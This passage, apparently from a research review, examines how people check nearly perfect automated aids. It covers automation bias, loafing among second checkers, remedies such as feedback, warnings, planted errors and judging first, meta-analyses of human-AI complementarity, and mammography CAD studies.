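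The ideal user corrects even fewer of the aid's errors, only 38 per cent. So in a task of this kind, correcting few errors does not show that someone is using the aid badly. It may result from leaving the aid's correct answers alone, which, under the break-even rule, matters more as the aid improves.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats the decision to accept advice as a detection task, in which the person tries to tell correct advice from incorrect. Even people who were poor at this could do well by accepting advice freely, provided that the AI was more accurate than they were, because the more accurate party is right more often when the two disagree. If an operator is right 77 per cent of the time and their errors are independent of the aid's, a 93 per cent aid will be right in about four disagreements out of five, and a 99.9 per cent aid in about 293 out of 294. The operator would need very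 strong evidence to justify overruling the 99.9 per cent aid.

A good aid can also lead operators to gather weaker evidence of their own, as the effort models predict. Meyer and Kuchar describe an early experiment in which people listened for a sound while a light indicated when it was likely. Most participants gave the light too little weight. When it was highly accurate, however, they seemed to listen less carefully and rely on it more, even though listening alone could still be more accurate than the light. Paying less attention reduces a person's d′, whereas distrust affects their threshold, so an operator who has largely stopped looking may still overrule the machine after only a glance.

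For the same reason, telling people to trust a machine more, or less, will usually reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other. Meyer and Kuchar calculated that when people trust an aid too much, the performance of the person and aid together falls towards that of the aid alone, and when they trust it too little, it falls towards that of the person alone. If the aid is nearly perfect, too much trust lowers performance only slightly, while too little can lower it a great deal. Advice to be sceptical of machines therefore suits poor aids much better than good ones, unless people can see some sign of when a good aid has failed.

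### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The experiments with dots and luggage could not easily show a change in effort, since everyone had to look at the same images. Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters measured effort directly. In it, 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adults that included a numeracy test, so each decision had a correct answer. Recruiters worked without AI or with one of three AIs, and those with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was. They received feedback on the first 12 applications, and Dell'Acqua analysed the other 32.

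| AI provided | AI alone is right | Recruiter with AI is right | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| Weaker | 75% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| Better | 85% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 100% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua concluded that recruiters with the better AI had "fallen asleep at the wheel". Their behavior only partly supports this, since they spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI and opened about as many sections of it. The two AI groups differed because the weaker AI made recruiters work longer than they would have alone. They may have felt they had to check its recommendations.

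The evidence that the weaker AI led to better decisions is thin. Recruiters who used it were correct about one percentage point more often, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.52). They did better on a ten-point score that also took account of their confidence, but that difference was only marginally significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. Dell'Acqua told one group that its AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other that its AI had performed "well" and made "some". The wording may have affected how hard people worked.

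Collins's main objection is that the comparison leaves out the AI working alone. The better AI alone would have been right 85 per cent of the time, about ten percentage points above the recruiters who used either imperfect AI. Recruiters who used the better AI were right 74 per cent of the time, so they must have overruled at least one in eight of its correct recommendations, however many of its errors they corrected. An employer who wanted accurate decisions would have gained far more by letting the better AI decide than by giving recruiters a worse one to keep them alert.

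The recruiters with the perfect AI come closest to people checking a nearly perfect machine. Dell'Acqua told them that its recommendations had been correct more than 99 per cent of the time. They still spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, and rejected about 15 per cent of its recommendations, all of them correct. Recruiters with more hiring experience gained less from it, and Dell'Acqua thought they were more inclined to rely on their own judgement. But the recruiters had seen only eight of its recommendations confirmed before the part that counted, and the whole job took about an hour. People who had watched such a machine succeed for a year might well overrule it less.

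## Experiments on second checkers and on ways to restore checking

If people check less because a machine is also checking, an organisation can add a second person or try to get the first to check as carefully as they would alone. Experiments have tested both approaches. Adding a second person has improved detection much less than the product rule predicts, and most of the other remedies make people put more effort into checking but don't make their checks independent of the machine's.

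### Two people watching one machine

Skitka repeated the simulated flights with 144 students, 48 of whom flew alone and 96 in pairs. All had the automated aid, which was again silent on six events and wrong on six others. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map, and also worked on multiplication problems that stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

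On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six silent events, and pairs did not do significantly better than individuals. If two people each miss 1.85 of six events, and their misses are independent, they will both miss only about 0.6 events. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would probably have detected a difference that large. Pairs also followed about as many wrong instructions as individuals did.

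The co-pilots' arithmetic may explain part of this result. So may their lack of buttons, since a co-pilot who noticed a gauge in the red had to alert the pilot within ten seconds. But the co-pilots may also have left the watching to the pilot. Psychologists call this social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task because someone else shares it. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. According to a review by Karau and Williams, people work hard on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their own effort to affect a result they value, and someone who shares a task with a nearly perfect machine can affect the result very little.

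Cymek and colleagues measured checking directly in 36 people who spent 48 minutes running a simulated chemical plant. One of their three tasks was to supervise an automatic controller, and they could verify each of its 144 decisions by opening two readings. Some worked alone, while others understood that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same decisions and that only the pair's joint result would count.

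On average, people working alone fully checked 112 decisions. People with a partner each checked 85, and the two partners together covered 125. The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real gain. The averages suggest a modest gain, since individuals left 32 decisions unchecked and pairs left 19. If two people had each checked as much as they would alone, and had chosen their checks independently, they would have left about seven. The pairs' advantage was clearest in the first eight minutes and then mostly disappeared, because people working alone began to check more and people with partners checked slightly less. The controller never made a mistake, so the experiment could not measure how many faults either group would have caught.

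Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which the automation failed. People who shared the monitoring, and expected only a team result, found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone. Together, two partners found no more failures than one person working alone. If the partners' misses had been independent, the pair would still have found more, unless the person working alone already found about nine in ten. So either people working alone found about that many or more, partners tended to miss the same failures, or the pair's advantage was too small to detect.

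In many workplaces, the second person checks the work after the first has finished. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people inspected chemical products one after the other. The second inspectors could see how well the first had done. When the first inspector made almost no errors, the second checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who inspected alone. Hiding the first inspector's record would remove this reason to check less, although the second would still know that someone had already looked.

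### Checking after a robot, and looking without seeing

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch then replaced the first inspector with a robot arm. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone, and the others received boards on which the robot appeared to have marked the defects in red, but the experimenters had prepared the marks. All defects were marked on the first 240 boards, but five defects on the last 80 were unmarked. Each image was blurred except inside a small window that the student moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the student uncovered, and for how long.

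Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five unmarked defects, missing 34 per cent, while students working alone found 4.2 and missed 15 per cent. Yet both groups uncovered about 90 per cent of each board, spent about the same time on it, and rated their own effort equally high.

The evidence is modest. Each student had only five chances to miss a defect, and the reported statistics would give a p-value of about 0.07 in a two-sided test. Practice may also have contributed, because by the time the five defects appeared, the students working alone had spent about an hour finding defects that the robot had marked for the others.

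Cymek and colleagues suspect that students in the robot group kept moving the window over the boards but paid less attention to what it revealed. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". Manzey and colleagues had found clearer signs of it in their simulated space capsule, where an aid gave a wrong diagnosis after a long run of correct ones. In their first experiment, 18 of 42 people followed the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to refute it. People who caught the error spent longer than usual on the readings that contradicted the diagnosis, while those who missed it did not.

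In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation immediately after the decision and asked people what the readings had shown. Five people had opened all the necessary readings and still followed the wrong diagnosis. Four of them could not correctly report what they had seen, and three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much lower. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed the aid anyway.

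These results weaken the conclusion from Bahner's experiments that people follow wrong diagnoses mainly because they do not open the readings. They also mean that checking is harder to supervise, because a log of which screens an operator opened is poor evidence that the operator took in what was on them.

### Individual feedback and accountability

Expecting feedback on individual performance can prevent loafing. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, a third group shared the monitoring but expected such feedback afterwards. They checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, and two partners now did better than one person. Expecting feedback does not help with failures that are hard for everyone, which both partners may still miss.

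To give useful feedback, a supervisor must know which failures each person should have caught. If a machine errs once in 1,000 cases, the supervisor will have almost nothing to report for months. The supervisor could count checks instead, but that would reward people for opening readings even if they paid no attention to them.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants checked programs written by an AI agent. They completed three tasks, saw which of their programs had failed, and then completed three more. The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They made extra checks about as often as before, but the checks more often led them to recognise the defect. One participant described suspecting a "trap" after learning of a failure. Because everyone saw their results, the experiment cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. Participants remained about as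 confident as before, so the feedback did not help them tell when they had missed something.

Telling people that they are accountable does less. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on airline pilots in simulated flights, their performance did not change significantly. Pilots who felt accountable did perform better. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) likewise found less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy. But careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, so these findings do not show that an employer can create the feeling by assigning responsibility.

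BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a similar failure in hiring. Showing users ratings on several factors instead of one overall score helped, but reminding them that the final decision was theirs did not. Unlike the reminder, separate ratings give a recruiter new evidence to compare with the application.

### Training, prompts and warnings

Skitka's crew experiment also compared three kinds of training. One group was told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and a second was told that they must. A third learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. On average, the first group followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, the second 3.31, and the third 2.59. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, which had no effect.

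None of this changed the number of silent events that students missed, and these are the errors that matter most when a near-perfect alarm fails to sound. This is probably because silence, unlike a wrong instruction, gives people no occasion to check. The training is cheap, but students who had it still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested warnings in an imaginary medical task. Participants classified tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells, which people can do almost perfectly without help. An AI advised them correctly on most samples but was always wrong about one type. In the first experiment, people who were told that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time copied fewer of its errors than people who were told nothing about its accuracy. Describing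 the same AI as 80 per cent correct did not clearly reduce copying.

In the second experiment, a general warning about possible AI bias and mistakes reduced errors on the misleading samples from about 30 to 17 per cent. The third experiment repeated the warning with 243 people and added a group who never saw the AI's advice. The table gives the share of misleading samples that each group got wrong, first while the AI was advising two of the groups and then after it stopped.

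| Group | While the AI advised | After it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| AI and a warning | 32% | 15% |
| AI without a warning | 35% | 24% |
| Never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The warning made no significant difference while the AI was advising people. Those who received it still made eight times as many errors as people without the AI. The warning seems to have helped afterwards, by making people less likely to repeat the AI's mistake in their own decisions.

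A warning takes almost no effort to give, and in this easy task it did not noticeably make people reject good advice on the clearer samples. It might do so on a harder task, because people who distrust a nearly perfect machine overrule many more correct answers than wrong ones.

### Practice with failures

People seem less likely to follow an automated aid's wrong diagnosis if they have seen the aid fail than if they have only been told it can. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, all 88 engineering students were told that the aid was imperfect and that they should check its diagnoses. Half of them also saw it give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid failed at the end, two of these 44 students followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail.

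The early failure also had a lasting effect on checking. Students who had experienced it opened 97 per cent of the necessary readings over the session, against 92 per cent for the others. Their trust in the aid recovered slowly over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they went on checking. This is attractive for an organisation because people can trust a good machine and still verify its diagnoses.

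The benefit may not always last. In *Looks Fine to Me*, some faulty programs failed a visible test, while others passed the tests but contained a hidden defect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct program came in between. The second figure is very uncertain because it comes from just six people. Across the whole experiment, participants fixed about 40 per cent of hidden defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure. One possible reason for the difference from the space capsule experiment is that a failed test makes the problem obvious, which may encourage people to expect that faulty programs will fail visibly.

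Practice with failures restores effort, and perhaps attention, but the operator still starts from the machine's diagnosis. The practice takes simulator time, and organisations would probably have to repeat it. Manzey's students worked with the aid for two hours at most, so their results are little evidence of how an operator would behave a year after last seeing a failure.

### Planted errors

An organisation whose machine almost never fails can plant known errors among the real cases. Supervisors can then base feedback on how people handle these errors, and the organisation doesn't have to wait several years to learn how many errors people catch.

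In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts objected to 44 per cent of the planted errors and to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught 55 per cent of the errors that were four points out, but only 29 per cent of those that were two points out. Suppose the experts had replaced every rating they objected to, correcting the wrong ones and spoiling the right ones. By the break-even rule, they would have reduced errors only if the AI was wrong in more than about 18 per cent of cases.

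Evidence that planting errors makes people more careful is indirect. The effort models predict it, and May and colleagues found that people detected more of a machine's failures when it failed more often. Planting errors would again affect people's effort rather than their independence. The benefit would depend on how closely the planted errors resemble the machine's real ones. If the machine fails only on strange cases that nobody has thought of, staff may get very good at finding planted errors and still miss the real ones.

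Planting errors has drawbacks too. People spend time on false problems, and someone must remove every planted error before it does harm. The measured catch rate may also overstate how well the checkers perform. About a quarter of the expert judgements in *EduPanel* concerned planted errors, so the experts had far more reason to be suspicious than anyone who checks a nearly perfect machine.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

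Having people record a decision before they see the machine's answer comes closest, of all the remedies, to restoring independence, because they cannot copy an answer they have not seen. Blind second checks between two people work the same way, as when two radiologists read the same mammogram separately.

Even when people judge first, their judgments are not fully independent of the machine's. Some cases are hard for both. The eye specialists in Gadala's study made different first decisions when they knew that a computer's estimate was coming. Vicente and Matute's third experiment showed that people who judge first may also repeat errors they learned from the machine earlier. The warning in Vicente and Matute's study could help, since people who received it did not differ significantly from the group that never had the AI.

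The main drawback is that the person must do the whole job on every case, so the machine no longer saves labour. Someone must also settle the disagreements. Suppose a person is right 95 per cent of the time and a machine 99.9 per cent, their errors are independent, and every answer is yes or no. In 10,000 cases they will disagree about 509 times, and the person will be right in only nine or ten of those. If the organisation always accepts the person's answer, it will make 500 errors, compared with ten if it used the machine alone. If it always accepts the machine's answer, the person's work changes nothing. To benefit from the person's work, the organisation needs a third check accurate enough to identify those nine or ten cases.

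This remedy also suits some jobs better than others. A radiologist judges a series of images, but an operator watching gauges has no separate cases and may not know that there is anything to decide. A plant could delay its alarm by a few seconds so the operator can respond first, but only if its faults develop slowly enough for the delay to be safe.

### Changing who checks what

Loafing depends on two parties doing the same work, so an organisation could give each a different part. The machine might watch temperatures while the operator watches for leaks. The operator then has a reason to look, because nobody else is checking for leaks. But this gives up redundancy, so if the machine misses a high temperature, no one else is monitoring for it.

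A plant could also switch the machine off for randomly chosen periods, so that the operator regularly has to work alone. This would keep skills in use and show how well people perform without help. However, the better the machine, the more extra faults will be missed while it is off. In the earlier example, an alarm catches 990 faults in 1,000 and an operator working alone catches 900. If the plant switches the alarm off for 5 per cent of the time, the operator will face about 50 faults alone and miss five of them, where the alarm would have missed half of one. The alarm will miss between nine and ten faults during the rest of the year. To make up for the extra misses, the practice would have to make the operator catch nearly half of those, in addition to any they already catch.

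Thackray and Touchstone's radar experiment suggests a version with fewer drawbacks, since the search for Xs may have kept their students scanning the altitudes. A plant could similarly give the operator a separate task that requires looking at the gauges the alarm monitors. The alarm would stay on all the time, and the operator would have a reason to look at the gauges even when it was silent. But the second task would take up attention, and it would help only with faults that show up where the task makes the operator look.

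## Meta-analyses: when people and machines together beat either alone

Making people check more carefully is worthwhile only if they and the machine then do better than the machine would alone. One experiment can settle this for one task and one machine, while meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, show how often people improve on the machine's results and under what conditions.

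### Two yardsticks

Researchers call it augmentation when people do better with a machine than without it. Complementarity is harder to achieve, because the person and the machine together must also beat the machine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with advice from an AI. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, so accuracy was four percentage points lower when people made the decision.

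Augmentation is easy to achieve when the AI is more accurate than its user, because the user only has to follow its advice. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* raises the question of why a person should then take part at all, unless for legal or ethical reasons. Augmentation is still the right test when the law requires a person to decide or when the software cannot work alone. For a near-perfect monitor that could run by itself, the right test is complementarity.

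Complementarity is a blunt measure, though. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it as a yes-or-no property. A pair qualifies even if it beats the machine by only one case in a million, whatever the person's wages. If performance is measured by accuracy, a pair that prevents a disaster but is slightly less accurate than the machine does not qualify. Where rare errors do great damage, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest weighting each kind of error by its expected cost.

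### Older syntheses

Earlier meta-analyses mostly tested whether people do better with an aid than without one. Wickens and Dixon (2007) asked how unreliable an aid must be before people do better without it. They scored 35 comparisons from 16 studies by whether the aid had significantly helped or harmed performance, then fitted a line through the scores. The line crossed zero, the point where an aid neither helps nor harms, at a reliability of 70 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 63 to 77 per cent).

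Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US aviation authority, which wanted to know how accurate a warning of conflicts between aircraft had to be. They used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance, and dropped studies without a proper comparison group. The crossing point moved only to 65 per cent, but the confidence interval widened to 39–72 per cent. Only two of the 12 studies, both from the same research group, showed an aid doing any harm, and without them there would have been no crossing point.

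Whether an aid meets the threshold also depends on which cases are counted. One aid in the analysis by Rein and colleagues was 95 per cent reliable but announced only 40 per cent of the events it was meant to detect. The aircraft warning passed the 65 per cent threshold when the analysts counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly ignored, but not when they left those pairs out.

A near-perfect machine is far above either threshold, so these results suggest that people will do better with it than alone, but they do not show that the two together will do better than the machine alone. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes the usual pattern with highly reliable aids, in which people do better than they would alone but worse than if they had depended on the aid completely.

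Other experiments compared higher and lower degrees of automation. Across 18 of them, people with more automation tended to do better while the automation worked (an average rank correlation of 0.51) and worse when it failed and they had to take over (−0.34). The loss was more consistent (−0.90) when the more automated version chose an action as well as analysing the information, but that figure appears to rest on only two experiments. Rank correlations measure how consistently more automation helped or harmed performance, not the size of the effect.

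Automated advice can also lead people to abandon correct decisions. When Friedman and colleagues tested a diagnostic program, clinicians dropped their correct decision for the program's wrong advice in 6 per cent of cases. This figure alone does not show that the program was harmful, because its correct advice may have fixed more decisions than that.

### What the newer meta-analyses found

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They kept 74 of 5,126 papers, and those 74 contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. Because the experiments used different measures, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

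People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. The table shows how the second figure varied.

| Experiments | Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| AI more accurate than the person | −0.54 |
| Person more accurate than the AI | +0.46 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
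| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |

The gain in creative tasks could be due to chance, though the difference between creative and decision tasks probably is not. Monitoring is a decision task, and a near-perfect monitor is by definition more accurate than almost any person, so monitoring with one falls into both of the groups where adding a person made results worse. However, in more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI advised and the person decided. The averages are therefore weak evidence about machines that act unless someone stops them.

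Explaining the AI's advice or showing its confidence made no significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people, so the 0.64 may be too high. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the person or the AI alone.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss, which suggested that the earlier losses might be temporary. But the losses reappeared in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of generative AI in which AI agents find the papers, extract the numbers and update the results. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons, nearly all from studies that the earlier analysis did not include. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than the better of people alone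 and AI alone. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the loss to 0.20.

The −0.35 comes from only 54 experiments, whereas 451 compared people with and without AI, so most experiments on generative AI cannot show whether the person was needed. The automated method may also make mistakes. When a model from another company rechecked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, it found no wrong numbers, but its decisions about which papers to include matched the original ones only 83 per cent of the time. Most of the mismatches happened because the second model could not get the full text.

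The newer analysis also found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments of this kind, too few to tell whether dividing the work helps. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

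*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) objects that the experiments in the 2024 analysis may have given people little chance to learn and so adapt how they used the AI. This may explain part of the loss, but it cannot explain all such losses, because Bartlett and McCarley told participants the right answer after every image and the participants still did worse than the aid.

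Some pairs do outperform either member alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed stock with advice from a language model that had seen the output of a standard ordering algorithm. They scored 0.534 on average. When either the person or the language model worked from the algorithm's output without the other, the better score was 0.484.

### Three conditions for complementarity

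Suppose that a person and a machine each give an answer, and that the person keeps any answer the two share. Only their disagreements can then change the result. Let P be the number of cases in which only the person is right, M the number in which only the machine is right, and q the share of these disagreements that the pair settles correctly. The pair beats both the person and the machine if:

q > (the larger of P and M) / (P + M)

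This requires three things. The person and the machine must make different errors, because if P or M is zero, one of them is never right when the other is wrong, and the pair cannot beat the better one. They must be about equally accurate, so that P and M are similar and q need only exceed about one half. And someone must be able to tell which of them is right in a particular case, which q measures.

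The table applies the rule to 1,000 cases, of which the person gets 800 right. In the first two columns, the person is also wrong in 40 per cent of the cases the machine gets wrong. In the last column, the machine makes only one error and the person gets that case right, which is the best possible outcome.

| | Machine 85% right | Machine 95% right | Machine 99.9% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 710 | 770 | 799 |
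| Only the person right (P) | 90 | 30 | 1 |
| Only the machine right (M) | 140 | 180 | 200 |
| Both wrong | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Machine alone is right | 850 | 950 | 999 |
| Pair is right, if q is 80% | 894 | 938 | 960 |
| q needed to beat the machine | 61% | 86% | 99.5% |

A pair that settles four out of five disagreements correctly gets 44 more cases right than the machine alone when the machine is 85 per cent accurate, but 12 fewer when it is 95 per cent accurate and 39 fewer when it is 99.9 per cent accurate. All three pairs do much better than the person alone, so a study that measured only augmentation would count each one as a success.

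The rule helps explain why pairs do better when the person is the stronger partner. If errors were independent, people in the experiment with fake hotel reviews settled about 60 per cent of disagreements correctly but needed 69 per cent. In the same researchers' bird-identification experiment, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. By the same calculation, people settled 86 per cent of disagreements correctly and needed only 61 per cent. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

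Seven clinical studies in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* allow a more direct test, because clinicians recorded their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. In three studies, the final decisions were more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone. The clinicians in these studies were slightly more accurate than the AI. They needed to resolve 52 to 58 per cent of their disagreements with it correctly to outperform both, and they resolved 58 to 86 per cent. In the other four studies, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who needed to resolve 56 to 68 per cent correctly but managed only 49 to 56 per cent, little better than chance.

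The paper calls this failure a "dominance trap" and suggests that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But its own counts indicate that clinicians in the four unsuccessful studies did worse than the AI mainly because they ignored good advice. They kept 66 per cent of their wrong answers when the AI was right, but gave up only 14 per cent of their right answers when the AI was wrong. All four studies used a simulated AI, however, and clinicians might treat a real one differently.

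### When a statistical model settles the disagreements

People may settle disagreements badly even when their answers contain useful information. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by combining the answers with a statistical model. They had 145 people and several neural networks sort the same blurred photographs into 16 categories, such as bears and boats. The model estimated how accurate the people and networks were, how closely their confidence rose and fell together, and how much weight to give each level of confidence.

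The correlation between a person and a network was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two networks. A person therefore adds more new information to a network than a similar network would. Confidence ratings also helped the model identify who was right. On the most distorted images, its accuracy was 63.6 per cent using only the answers, 68.6 per cent with people's ratings of low, medium or high confidence added, and 72.2 per cent with the networks' confidence added as well.

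Steyvers and colleagues compared pairs made up of one person and one machine with pairs of people and pairs of machines. Beating two machines is harder than beating one, but the comparison is realistic for an organisation that could buy a second machine instead of employing a monitor. They found that the mixed pair outperformed both alternatives only when the person and the machine were about equally accurate.

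The width of the band follows from the ideal-team formula. If h and a measure how well the person and the machine tell right answers from wrong ones, and ρ and ρ′ are the correlations between person and machine and between two machines, the mixed pair beats two equally good machines when:

(h² + a² − 2ρha) / (1 − ρ²) > 2a² / (1 + ρ′)

With the correlations that Steyvers and colleagues used for their prediction, 0.33 and 0.71, a person is a better addition than a second machine only if a is less than about 1.4 times h. In a yes-or-no task, someone who is right 84 per cent of the time would then be the better addition only if the machine was right less than about 92 per cent of the time. If the person's errors were unrelated to the machine's, this limit would rise to about 99 per cent. If the machine was right 99.9 per cent of the time, a second copy would be more useful than even this person,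 as long as the two machines' errors were no more correlated than those of two networks in the study.

### The conditions with a near-perfect machine

A person who is right 80 per cent of the time and a machine that is right 99.9 per cent of the time do not meet the condition of being about equally accurate, so they must meet the other two almost perfectly.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, conclude that near-perfect partners can outperform either one alone only if their errors are almost uncorrelated. Their formula is a poor basis for this conclusion, because it is exact only when both partners are close to guessing, and for equally accurate partners its limit on the correlation rises with accuracy instead of falling. But simple arithmetic supports a similar conclusion for a person working with a near-perfect machine. If the person is wrong in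 200 of 1,000 cases and the machine's only error is in one of those 200, the correlation between their errors is just 0.06. An investigator could easily mistake this for independence, even though the person would never correct the machine.

The person's confidence also becomes a much weaker guide to which of the two is right. Suppose the person feels sure in 60 per cent of cases where only they are right and 10 per cent of cases where only the machine is right, and the pair follows the person only when they feel sure. With the 85 per cent machine in the table, the person corrects 54 errors and adds 14, for a gain of 40. With the 99.9 per cent machine, the person corrects 0.6 of an error on average and adds 20. To break even, the person would have to feel sure 200 times as often when right as when wrong.

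Information that only the person has can provide evidence this strong. An operator who knows that a fitter disconnected a sensor this morning has good reason to disregard its alarm's silence. This is a "broken leg" case, and it can meet all the conditions at once. The operator and the machine make different errors because they have different information, and the operator knows that they are more accurate than the machine in these few cases.

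The break-even rule still applies, so an operator who correctly claims 90 exceptions in a million cases must wrongly claim fewer than 90. An employer could help by allowing overrides based only on facts that someone else can confirm, such as a disconnected sensor or a visible leak.

The operator might do better still by recording that the sensor is disconnected. The alarm system can then treat its readings as missing, and nobody has to remember the disconnection when a fault occurs hours later. The operator's job becomes finding out what the machine cannot detect, by inspecting equipment and talking to maintenance staff. This kind of divided work did better in the 2026 meta-analysis, and it does not require anyone to watch the gauges that the machine already monitors.

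## Trials and field data from medical screening

Breast screening programmes have tried several ways of dividing work between people and machines, on hundreds of thousands of women. In many of these programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray) separately, and a group discusses any that either finds suspicious. A machine can join the two readers, replace one of them or replace both. Programmes later learn of many cancers they missed when the women fall ill before their next screening.

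### The older prompting tools

The breast screening model described earlier grew out of research on R2 ImageChecker, a tool that American regulators approved in 1998. It marked about 90 per cent of cancers in one evaluation but also placed an average of two marks on each woman's images, most of them on harmless features. In a British trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases, including 60 cancers, once with the tool's marks and once without. The marks did not significantly change how many women with cancer, or how many healthy women, the readers recalled for further tests.

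The tool had missed only about 16 of the trial's cancers, too few to show how its failures affect readers. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) therefore used 60 new cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the tool had missed. It had left nine of the 20 unmarked and put marks only in the wrong places on the other 11. Twenty readers who saw the tool's output recalled 52 per cent of the cancers. To find out whether these cancers were simply hard to see, the researchers gave the same cases without the output to 19 other readers, who recalled 68 per cent.

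| Type of case | Correct decisions with the tool | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, unmarked | 94% | 88% |

The gap was widest for unmarked cancers. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the images, even to experienced readers who knew where to look. Excluding those six, readers made correct decisions on 33 per cent of unmarked cancers with the tool and 54 per cent without it.

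The researchers had not planned the comparison, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The readers with the tool had all taken part in the British trial, in which the tool missed about 30 per cent of cancers, and nobody told them that it would now miss two thirds. Four of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards thought the tool had missed the same proportion as before. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a tool's failures can mislead experts who are used to the tool, but it does not show how often this happens in a clinic.

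The readers with the tool also recalled fewer cases of every type, including cancers that it had marked correctly, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. In signal detection terms, their threshold for recall was higher by about a third of a standard deviation for four of the five types, and by about 0.7 for unmarked cancers. A general reluctance equal to the smaller increase would explain about half the gap on unmarked cancers. But the tool may also have caused that general reluctance, since Gadala's eye specialists raised their threshold too when they expected a computer's estimate.

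### Why the marks made no difference on average

*Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) reanalyzes data from the British trial. Without the tool, readers missed the cancer in 741 of 2,994 decisions. The tool had correctly marked the cancer in 314 of the 741, so readers would have missed only 427 if they had acted on every correct mark and still caught every cancer they had caught without the tool. Their misses fell by only 18, because with the tool they recalled 220 cancers that they had missed without it but missed 202 that they had recalled without it.

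Experts often judge the same image differently on two occasions, so many of these changes probably had nothing to do with the tool. But when the tool had marked the cancer, 147 changes were for the better and 113 for the worse. When it had not, 73 were for the better and 89 for the worse. The average effect was near zero because help and harm nearly cancelled out, so a clinic with a different mix of cases could see more of either.

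Researchers watching readers at work saw them use the tool to make decisions, although its designers meant it only to direct their attention. One reader said of a difficult case that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go". Others treated the absence of a mark as a reason not to recall the patient. Alberdi and colleagues found no evidence that readers searched unmarked images less carefully, so something other than complacency may explain much of the harm.

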